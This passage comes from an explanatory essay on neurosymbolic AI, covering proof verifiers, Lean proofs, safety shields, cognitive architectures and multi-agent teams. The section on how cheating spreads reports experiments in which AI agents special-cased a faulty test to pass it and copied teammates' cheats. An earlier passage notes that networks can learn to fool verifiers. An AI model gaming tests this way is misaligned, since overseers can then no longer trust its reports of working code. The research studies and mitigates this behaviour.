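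These methods show that a neural network can learn by gradient descent while a symbolic program does the reasoning, although combining the two can take a lot of computation and the learning signal may be poor. This counts against a common objection to hybrids. According to Scientific American, the AI researcher Yann LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning.

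### How much the rules contribute

Recent experiments with robots and simulated households support the case for hybrids on tasks that require planning. Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes a 2026 study by Timothy Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University. A robot had to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack one block at a time without placing a larger block on a smaller one. With three blocks, a system that combined neural networks with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best of the vision-language-action models, which control a robot directly from images and instructions. With four blocks, which were not part of training, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the other models never finished. The hybrid also used nearly 100 times less energy.

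In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a vision-language model looks for the few facts relevant to a household task and writes them in a formal planning language. A symbolic planner then works out what to do. These agents completed 94.5–99.5% of tasks in one simulator and 90.3–97.8% in another, depending on the model. A small model with the planner was more reliable than a much larger model that did the planning without one.

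Both results come from settings with unusually clear rules. The Tower of Hanoi has a complete set of rules, and the household planner has a formal description of actions and their effects. A robot in a real kitchen may encounter a jammed drawer that no rule covers. Marcus acknowledges that the Tufts system was purpose-built and a more general system would have to work out what each situation requires.

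Marcus makes a much broader claim in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, where he credits the success of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to its neurosymbolic design. He writes that its leaked source code contains a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points. The leak shows that Claude Code contains a good deal of hand-written logic, as most software does, but not how much this logic contributes to the agent's success. To find out, someone would have to compare how the same language model performs with and without it.

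Rich Sutton still opposes this approach. He told Nature that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake." In 2020, Marcus objected that the examples in Sutton's original argument came from closed domains such as games, whereas common sense is open-ended. This is a fair objection to extending Sutton's history to every kind of task, but it also makes hand-written rules less attractive, because designers are least able to write down all the rules for an open-ended domain. The robot experiments cannot settle the disagreement, because Sutton also expects built-in knowledge to help at first.

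Belle and Marcus think hybrids are probably necessary for trustworthy AI but not a "magic bullet", and they acknowledge that a network may break rules its training encouraged it to follow. Marra and colleagues warn that wrong or overly strict rules can make a system worse. They recommend testing when symbolic structure improves robustness and how much the benefit depends on the rules remaining valid in a new setting.

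Such tests need a clear way to compare designs, which the field does not yet have. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing systems on four scales: how explicitly they reason, what assurances they give, how well people and the system can exchange knowledge, and how they combine learning with existing knowledge. The paper applies these scales to systems ranging from AlphaGo to networks with built-in laws of physics, but the scales are only qualitative and have no agreed measurements. Developers also face a learning curve and a lack of user-friendly tools, libraries and unifying frameworks, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2026). Even a developer who knows the right rules may therefore find it easier to train an ordinary network.

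## Neural systems that propose and symbolic systems that check

DeepProbLog's rules work on symbols that a neural network supplies, so if the network misreads a digit, the sum is wrong. In another kind of hybrid, the network produces a whole answer, such as a proof or a plan, and a symbolic program called a verifier accepts or rejects it by explicit rules. This approach has had its greatest successes in mathematics. It is harder to use elsewhere because few everyday goals can be stated exactly enough for a program to check whether an answer meets them.

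### Why checking helps

Suppose a system has to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633. A network proposes 83 and 104. The verifier multiplies them, gets 8,632, and rejects the pair, reporting that the product is 1 too small. The network revises its proposal, and the loop continues until the verifier accepts 89 and 97 or time runs out. Each check takes only one multiplication, though the network may need many guesses to find the factors.

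An exact verifier accepts every correct answer and no incorrect ones. Anything it accepts is therefore correct, even if the network is usually wrong. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1%, this is 9.6% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and 99.3% for 500. Reaching a 95% chance takes 299 attempts, or 2,995 if p is 0.1%. If p is 0, more attempts do not help, because the verifier can only check proposed answers.

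The formula overestimates how many problems the system will solve when the network cannot solve some of them at all. Suppose p is 2% on half of the problems and 0 on the rest, for an average of 1%. After 100 attempts at each problem, the system will have solved about 43% of them, instead of the 63% given by the formula, and it can never solve more than half. Error messages can raise p from one attempt to the next, but only if the network can use them.

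Flaws in the verifier matter most on hard problems. If it wrongly accepts a fraction f of incorrect answers, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

With p = 1% and f = 0.1%, 91% of accepted answers are correct. On a harder problem with p = 0.01%, only 9% of the answers accepted by the same verifier are correct. Training can make this worse, because a network rewarded for acceptance may learn to produce the wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

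An exact verifier rejects wrong answers even if the neural network proposing them is damaged, affected by irrelevant input or controlled by an attacker. If the data change, the system may find fewer answers, but those it accepts are still correct. When the system fails, it gives no answer, which is acceptable in mathematics but not for a car in traffic.

### AlphaGeometry

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, which combines a language model with a symbolic engine. The engine does most of the reasoning, using fixed geometric and algebraic rules to deduce everything it can from a problem's premises. If it gets stuck, the language model suggests an addition to the figure, and the engine tries again.

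For example, suppose triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The language model suggests adding D, the midpoint of BC. The three sides of triangle ABD then equal those of triangle ACD, so the triangles' angles match. Only the symbolic engine makes deductions, so a useless suggestion wastes time but cannot make the proof wrong.

Few human proofs existed in a suitable format, so the team generated its own training data. They created nearly a billion random sets of premises, ran the engine on them, and traced each conclusion back to the premises it needed. This produced about 100 million theorems. In one example, the engine proved that line HA is perpendicular to BC with the help of two further points, D and E. The conclusion does not involve D or E, so the language model learned to treat them as additions that a prover has to think of. About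 9 million of the theorems needed such additions.

The team tested several systems on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO):

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Wu's method, an algebraic technique and the previous best | 10 |
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with suggestions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with hand-written rules for additions | 18 |
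| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The engine alone solved more than half as many problems as the full system. With GPT-4's suggestions, it solved only one more, so the specially trained language model was needed for the rest. The test left out a quarter of the relevant geometry problems because the system's formal language could not express them.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof covers much more of mathematics because it uses Lean, a programming language for definitions, statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof. People usually write these proofs with tactics, which are commands that turn the current goal into simpler ones.

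Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, trained a network with 3 billion weights to read the current goals, suggest tactics and estimate how hard the rest of the proof will be. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean and explores the most promising branches further. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score. When a tactic splits a goal into parts that all need proof, only the longest part counts. If the parts need three and five more tactics, the score is −5 rather than −8.

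AlphaProof's network first learned from 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics and about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. It then trained by reinforcement learning on some 80 million Lean statements, which a language model had translated from about a million problems. Mistranslations were still useful, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove any valid statement. Lean both checked the final answers and supplied the training signal.

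For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates variants and trains on them before trying again. On two sets of competition problems, extending the search from two minutes to 12 hours on one specialised chip raised the success rate by more than 10 percentage points. Training on variants added another 15 points but took hundreds of chip-days per problem. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, it reached the score of a silver medallist after several days of computation.

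### Proofs too long to read

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge works at Anthropic and found the proof with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to check by reading.

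The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. It applied four tests from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean:

1. **Is the formal statement right?** The Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, where experts had examined its wording.
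2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory.

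The fourth test guards against flaws in the verifier. Xena notes that Lean has had a bug that could have let a false proof through. The checkers also ran on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check matters because anyone can "prove" a theorem in Lean by adding an axiom that assumes it.

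The first test was harder to apply to the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Some 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in 24 days as 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work exposed many small errors, such as missing assumptions and mistakes in tables, and 34 more noteworthy problems.

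The most substantial error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification of finite simple groups. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the new proof avoids the problem by a different route. Lean was useful here because it checks even the plausible-looking steps that a tired reader might skip.

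However, the formal statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them not in Mathlib. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list. The best evidence that these definitions are correct is that the proof succeeded. If one described the wrong group, the right group would be missing from the list, and the theorem would probably be false and so unprovable. A successful proof would not reveal a definition that was too broad, because such a definition would only make the theorem weaker.

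### What went wrong without a check

OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model on October 6, 2026. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two took from it. About 45% of the 722 came with Lean code, but Xena confirms that these three did not.

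This fits the case for verifiers but does not measure how much they help. Nobody has checked all of the roughly 400 other manuscripts, so their error rate is unknown. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning to readers that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues".

Lean code attached to a paper does not always cover the main result either. According to Xena, this is the case for about 38 of the 290 theorems released with code. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI did not claim that the code proves the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that it does.

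A written proof can be wrong even when its Lean translation proves the main theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0 instead of 1. When asked to translate this argument into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof, so Lean confirmed the theorem but not the user's argument.

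Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the written version uses four extra derivatives, while the matching Lean estimate needs five, so it is weaker. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) used AI agents to compare parts of Anthropic's Lean proof with the papers it drew on. The Lean proof established the right final theorem, but many intermediate results differed from the papers in scope or wording. These differences do not make the theorem less certain, but they matter to anyone who wants to reuse a lemma from the written version.

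### Planning with an outside checker

Plans suit this method because a program can simulate each action and report the first one that is impossible. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, 2024) describes a design called LLM-Modulo, in which a language model proposes a plan and a set of critics check it against the requirements. If a critic finds a fault, the model receives a description of it and tries again. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) summarises Kambhampati and colleagues' reasoning that language models are good at recalling knowledge and drawing analogies but poor at planning and at criticising their own plans.

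GPT-4 alone solved about a third of a set of block-stacking problems. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from a plan checker, it solved 82% of them and 70% of delivery problems. When unrelated words replaced the names of the objects and actions, it solved only about 10%, even with the checker. The rules and the checker had not changed, so the limit was the model's ability to propose a correct plan.

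Reasoning models soon weakened the claim that language models cannot plan. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) found that OpenAI's o1-preview, without a checker, solved 97.8% of the block-stacking problems and 52.8% of those with disguised names. Better models make a checker less necessary for finding a plan, but it is still useful for deciding which plans to trust, since nearly half of o1-preview's answers to the disguised problems were wrong.

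More recent systems often leave the planning to a symbolic program. In *SokoBench* (2026), reasoning models describe a box-pushing puzzle in a formal planning language, using game rules already written by people. A validator sends badly formed descriptions back, and a conventional planner solves the rest. This took considerably longer than letting the models reason alone. It also moves the risk of error into the description. If the model puts a box in the wrong square, the description may still pass validation, and the planner will then correctly solve a different puzzle. The household agents that relied on a planner faced the same risk.

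### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield is a verifier that sits between a neural controller and the world and blocks or replaces any action that would break a safety rule. Marra and colleagues distinguish this from penalising unsafe actions during training, which encourages a network to follow a rule but lets it trade safety against other goals. A shield can also work during training, so the system does not have to learn by causing accidents.

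Suppose a warehouse robot travels at 2 metres per second and can slow down by 1 metre per second every second. It needs 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres to stop. If the shield checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres before the next check. At this speed, the shield therefore applies the brakes unless the nearest obstacle is at least 2.2 metres away, so the robot can stop in time whatever commands the neural controller issues.

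That guarantee holds only if the distance is right. If the sensor can overestimate it by 0.3 metres, the shield must require a reading of 2.5 metres. If a wet floor halves the robot's braking power, the stopping distance doubles to 4 metres, and the original rule is no longer safe.

A margin does not help when the sensor misses an obstacle completely. The shield does not intervene, and if the obstacle is a person, their safety depends on the neural controller. If the sensor misses one person in 10,000, the chance of at least one miss over 10,000 independent encounters is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The robot's designer needs to avoid every failure, so repetition makes the task harder, whereas it helped the mathematician, who needs only one success.

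Shields also have to check more than one step ahead, because a rule that forbids only collisions on the next step would let the robot approach a wall too fast to stop. With five choices at each step, there are nearly 10 million possible sequences of ten actions to check, and uncertainty about the surroundings adds more cases. Finally, a shield needs a safe alternative to any action it blocks, such as stopping, which a warehouse robot can usually do but an aircraft in flight cannot.

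### Goals that nobody can state exactly

A verifier guarantees only the formal statement it checks. Suppose a programmer asks for code that sorts a list but requires only that the output be in order. Code that always returns an empty list passes. The programmer also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. Marra and colleagues note that, in general, a system can provably satisfy its specification and still fail to do what its user wanted. This is similar to a reasoning shortcut, but the mistake is in the rule rather than in the meaning a network gives to a symbol.

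Mistakes that make a statement too strong are easier to notice than mistakes that make it too weak. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and the statement cannot be proved. If the statement covered only exponents divisible by 4, it would be true and much easier to prove, and Lean would accept the proof, so someone would have to notice that it is not the full theorem.

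Bastounis and colleagues argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that this problem is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Their result concerns the task in general, so people can still check a particular statement, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis. One careful check of a short statement can then cover millions of lines of proof.

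Most goals outside mathematics have no formal statement that a program can check. No rule defines a helpful answer to a patient or a fair loan decision, although a program can check parts of them, such as whether a dose exceeds a legal limit. For the rest, developers often use learned critics, which can make the same kinds of mistakes as the models they judge. Guarantees about the checkable parts do not automatically extend to the whole system, and Marra and colleagues list the conditions under which they do as an open research problem.

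### Hybrid design or a general model with a tool

Advocates of neurosymbolic AI can reasonably claim these successes. Marra and colleagues count AlphaProof as an example of neural and symbolic parts in complementary roles. They also note that developers use solvers and proof checkers both to train leading models and to help them answer questions. On this view, every proof that relies on Lean comes from a hybrid system.

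The neural half, however, has become much less specialised. AlphaGeometry needed a language model trained from scratch on geometry, and AlphaProof had its own network and search program. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives mathematicians instructions for verifying their own papers with nothing more specialised than Lean and a subscription to a leading AI model. The proposer here is a general model that uses Lean much as it would any other program.

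Rich Sutton's argument against built-in knowledge also fits these results better than it first appears. Lean's kernel checks proofs but does not help find them. AlphaProof learned to find them through practice and search, the two methods Sutton favours. Its designers did rely on human knowledge in Mathlib, which supplied definitions and AlphaProof's first examples of formal proofs.

OpenAI's release suggests that a strong model can often find a proof without an accompanying formal proof, since more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code. It is unclear from the release how much Lean contributed to the model's training. In both accounts, a symbolic program with fixed rules accepts or rejects the finished proof. Replacing that program with another language model would save the work of formalisation but reintroduce the risk of accepting a proof with a sign error.

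## Agents built from separate modules

An AI agent works towards a goal in repeated steps, observing the result of each action before choosing the next. It needs to remember, plan and notice mistakes, and designers have often given these jobs to separate modules. Early designs relied on hand-written rules, while many current ones use several copies of a language model. Dividing the work improves performance on some tasks but severely reduces it on others. It also does less to stop failures from spreading than one might expect, partly because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes.

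### One decision in Soar

Soar and ACT-R are the best-known cognitive architectures, which are general-purpose programs for building agents out of fixed modules modelled on the human mind. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes both as having separate modules for perception, movement, memory for facts and memory for rules. These modules communicate almost entirely through a working memory, which holds the agent's view of its situation and goals.

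Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *NL2GenSym*, explain Soar's decision cycle with a puzzle. The agent has an unmarked 5-litre jug and an unmarked 3-litre jug, and has to measure out 1 litre. The first cycle could go like this:

1. Input: working memory receives the current state, in which both jugs are empty.
2. Elaboration: every rule whose conditions match fires. Some rules propose actions, such as filling either jug, and others rate the proposals.
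3. Selection: Soar picks the action with the best rating, say filling the 3-litre jug.
4. Application: further rules carry out the action by changing working memory, which now represents the 3-litre jug as full.
5. Output: Soar sends any commands to the other modules, and the next cycle begins.

The agent solves the puzzle in three more actions. It pours the 3 litres into the larger jug, refills the smaller one, and pours again until the larger jug is full, which leaves 1 litre in the smaller.

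If no rule determines which jug to fill first, Soar reaches an impasse. It makes the choice a subgoal and runs the same cycle on it, for example by working through the consequences of each option. Once it has an answer, it combines the rules that produced the answer into a new rule, so it can decide immediately next time. ACT-R is more restrictive because its main purpose is to model people. Its working memory is a fixed set of small buffers, and it fires one rule at a time. Laird points out that Soar's unlimited working memory makes complex agents easier to build but is a poorer model of human short-term memory.

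*Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) describes one such system, TacAir-Soar, which flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in a 48-hour simulated military exercise in 1997. It could pursue complex goals, coordinate with people and accept new orders in flight. According to *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (2011), its knowledge covered more than 450 subtasks, sometimes nested over ten levels deep.

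Cognitive architectures such as Soar lost popularity among AI researchers for two reasons, according to *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023). They work only in domains that logical statements can describe, and people had to write down the knowledge they use. Soar can learn new rules from its own reasoning and adjust its ratings of possible actions by trial and reward, but both kinds of learning start from what its programmers gave it.

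Language models can now help write Soar rules. In Yuan and colleagues' system, one language model turns a plain description of the jug puzzle into rules, Soar runs them, and a second language model suggests corrections. More than 86% of attempts produced working rules, and the best rules needed about twice the minimum number of cycles. However, the tests covered only jug puzzles, and the language models could consult existing Soar solutions to them.

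### CLARION's two levels

CLARION, which the cognitive scientist Ron Sun developed, pairs explicit rules with a neural network. The rules, at the top level, represent knowledge that a person could state, while the network, at the bottom level, represents skills that people cannot easily explain. Both levels can recommend actions.

*Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings* (2026) contrasts CLARION with ACT-R, which usually starts from stated facts and turns them into skills through practice. CLARION can learn a skill first and then derive a rule from it, so the designer does not have to supply every rule. For example, a robot's network might learn by trial and reward to turn left at a wall. CLARION can then extract the rule "if there is a wall ahead, turn left" and later broaden or drop it depending on how well it works. According to the same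 review, CLARION has reproduced fewer kinds of human behaviour than ACT-R and has not yet been shown to use what it has learned robustly.

In *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* (2024), Sun proposes using a language model as the implicit level. The model would provide far broader knowledge than CLARION's small networks, but its errors could also reach the explicit level, where they would look like carefully reasoned rules.

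### LeCun's six modules

Yann LeCun, who rejects hand-written symbolic rules, has also proposed a modular agent. His *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) fixes what each module does but leaves most of the content to training. Suppose a robot has to carry a cup across a room:

- Perception estimates the current state, such as where the cup and the furniture are.
- The world model predicts how the state will change if the robot takes a given action.
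- The cost module scores each predicted state, with a high cost for a spilled drink.
- Short-term memory stores past, current and predicted states along with their costs.
- The actor looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total predicted cost, carries out the start of it, and plans again.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to the task, for instance by telling perception to attend to the cup.

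The world model predicts an abstract summary of the scene instead of every pixel, so it can leave out details such as the flicker of a lamp. Part of the cost module stays fixed during training, so the designer can put permanent limits there. However, these limits apply to predicted states, so if the world model wrongly predicts that the cup will stay upright, the cost module has no predicted spill to penalise.

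LeCun left open how the configurator would learn to break a task into subgoals. Work since then has concentrated on the world model. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned mostly from internet video, and after further training on robot recordings it could plan simple robot arm movements by predicting their results. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that develops world models. There is still little evidence on how the six modules would work together, so the design's robustness remains largely undemonstrated.

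### A planner modelled on the prefrontal cortex

Taylor Webb and colleagues built a modular planner out of language models and published it in *Nature Communications* in 2025. Their preprint, *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (2023), matches the modules to parts of the prefrontal cortex. In the Tower of Hanoi, they divide the work as follows:

| Module | Job | Related brain region |
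|---|---|---|
| TaskDecomposer | Sets subgoals, such as freeing the largest disc | Anterior prefrontal cortex |
| Actor | Proposes moves | None given here |
| Monitor | Checks whether a proposed move breaks the rules | Anterior cingulate cortex |
| Predictor | Works out the position after a move | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| Evaluator | Estimates how close that position is to the goal | Orbitofrontal cortex |
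| Orchestrator | Decides when the agent has reached a subgoal | Anterior prefrontal cortex |

If the Monitor finds that a move would put a large disc on a small one, it returns an explanation of the error, and the Actor proposes another move. The planner can also look several moves ahead by using the Predictor and Evaluator to assess different sequences of moves.

The planner did significantly better in four kinds of task than other ways of using language models at the time, including asking a model to reason step by step, having several copies debate, and searching through a tree of possible thoughts. On the Tower of Hanoi, disabling the Monitor did the most harm, mainly because the agent then attempted illegal moves. Disabling the search or the TaskDecomposer also lowered the success rate. These modules therefore have specialised functions, although each is a language model with different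 instructions.

Single models have since improved a great deal. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) lists PlanBench among the planner's tests. OpenAI's o1-preview later solved that benchmark's block-stacking problems almost without error on its own. A reasoning model can propose a step, notice a mistake and revise its plan within one long text. The jobs that Webb and colleagues identified may still be necessary, but the advantage of giving them to separate modules in 2023 is weak evidence that a current model would benefit.

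### The code around a coding agent

A coding agent such as Claude Code is a language model inside an ordinary program. The program sends the model its instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model may reply with a request, for example to run the project's tests. If its permission rules allow this, the program runs the tests, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. It also shortens the conversation when it gets too long, and stops when the model makes no further request or reaches a limit.

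Sumers and colleagues describe such agents in the terms used for Soar, as having working and long-term memory, a set of internal and external actions, and a loop that chooses among them. They compare a language model to a collection of rules in which each rule has a probability. A Soar rule changes working memory in one fixed way, while a language model assigns probabilities to many possible continuations of a text. On this view, the surrounding program replaces Soar's decision cycle, and the model replaces the hand-written rules.

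Gary Marcus's claim that this makes Claude Code neurosymbolic is defensible under Henry Kautz's classification, in which a symbolic program that calls a neural network is the second of six types. But most of the knowledge in Soar's flight simulator was in its rules, whereas a coding agent's permission rules contain nothing about how to repair a bug. Compilers and tests do check the work explicitly, but human programmers also use them without being called neurosymbolic.

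An agent's robustness depends less on what its parts are called than on which failures its code prevents. A coded check that blocks deletions outside the project folder works like a shield, but the model may not follow the same rule if it appears only in its instructions.

### Teams of agents

Many developers now divide work among several language-model agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave every design the same tools and about the same total amount of computation, so each member of a team had less of it. The average success rates on three of the six benchmarks were, in percent:

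| Design | How the agents work together | Financial analysis | Planning in Minecraft | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 34.9 | 56.8 | 52.2 |
| Independent | Agents work alone, and a program joins their answers without comparing them | about 55 | 17.0 | 44.4 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate until they agree | 60.9 | 33.2 | 49.4 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results | 63.1 | 28.2 | 50.6 |
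| Hybrid | As centralised, but agents also talk to each other | 60.4 | 34.6 | 51.1 |

The best team was 80.8% better than the single agent in finance, and the worst was 70% worse in Minecraft. Across all six benchmarks, using a team lowered performance by 0.3% on average.

The structure of the tasks explains much of the difference. In finance, one agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the material and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, even though every agent could already see the inventory. The team used up its budget on messages.

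The paper also suggests that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This rule correctly predicted 94% of cases on the two coding benchmarks, but its support is weaker than the paper implies, because the term for this effect in the team's statistical model was no longer significant once they allowed for having only six benchmarks. The strongest AI models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also well behind today's.

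The paper reports that errors were "amplified" 17.2 times in independent teams and 4.4 times in centralised ones, compared with a single agent. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the text the agents produced, and not the increase in wrong answers. In the paper's summary figures, independent teams failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. The amplification measure did not significantly predict success once the analysis included the other measures of coordination.

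Teams whose agents checked each other's work, or had it checked by an orchestrator, made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while independent teams made 4.6% more. But centralised teams, which used an orchestrator, needed nearly four times as many turns as a single agent. Hybrid teams had coordination failures, such as misunderstood messages, in 12.4% of their runs, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams.

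### Where teams break down

Mert Cemri and colleagues (2025) examined such breakdowns in more detail. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that their taxonomy sorts 1,642 records of agents at work, from seven multi-agent frameworks, into 14 kinds of failure. These fall into three groups:

- System design: an agent ignores its task or role, repeats steps or loses track of the conversation.
- Misalignment between agents: an agent withholds information, ignores a colleague's message or fails to ask when something is unclear.
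- Verification: the team stops too early, or a check is missing or wrong.

The second group of failures occurs because work passes between modules. For example, an agent that knows a customer's deadline can fail to mention it to the agent that writes the schedule. A single agent with all the information would be less likely to overlook the deadline. But many of the other failures can also occur in a single agent. When *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to its own agents, 15.7% of the failures were repeated steps and 13.2% were actions that contradicted the agent's stated reasoning.

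*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that better models alone will not be enough, since even "organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" if their structure is flawed. This conclusion is reasonable for information lost between agents, but less convincing for repeated steps or forgotten instructions, which better models may well avoid.

### How cheating spreads

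A failure stays within one module only if other modules do not adopt it. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to treat the tests specially and to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway, for example by recognising that test's input and returning the wrong answer.

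When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Teams shared a record of their members' code, labeled to show whether the automatic tests had accepted it. After a teammate's accepted cheat appeared there, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was empty and there was nothing to copy, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with this sentence in their instructions, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and no such sentence.

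Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how cheating spreads through a larger organisation. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. One agent in each network always cheated, and 64 others always submitted honest code. On one problem, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

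That comparison alone does not prove that neighbours caused the cheating, because agents near each other may have been responding to something else. The experiments that changed only the record are better evidence of cause. Cheating also depended on the problem, since none of the 3,055 agents who worked on a second problem in these networks cheated.

Agents copied cheats even after a reviewer had rejected them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code cheated. The rejected code was still in the record, where other agents could see a method that passed the test. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would reduce cheating.

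Two other measures worked better:

- Warnings: when an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat, cheating fell from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84. The warning worked much less well once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, when 82% still cheated.
- A narrower channel: agents who had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%.

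The second result supports limiting what passes between agents. The notes filtered out most of the influence of the earlier cheat, though nobody designed them to do so.

Models also differed greatly in how often they cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All of the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the rates may be quite different in other work.

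### Why copies are not independent modules

Developers often add a second agent to check the first. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss an error 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If they always miss the same errors, the second checker adds nothing and the figure stays at 10%. In general, for two checkers that each miss a fraction q,

share missed by both = q² + φ × q × (1 − q)

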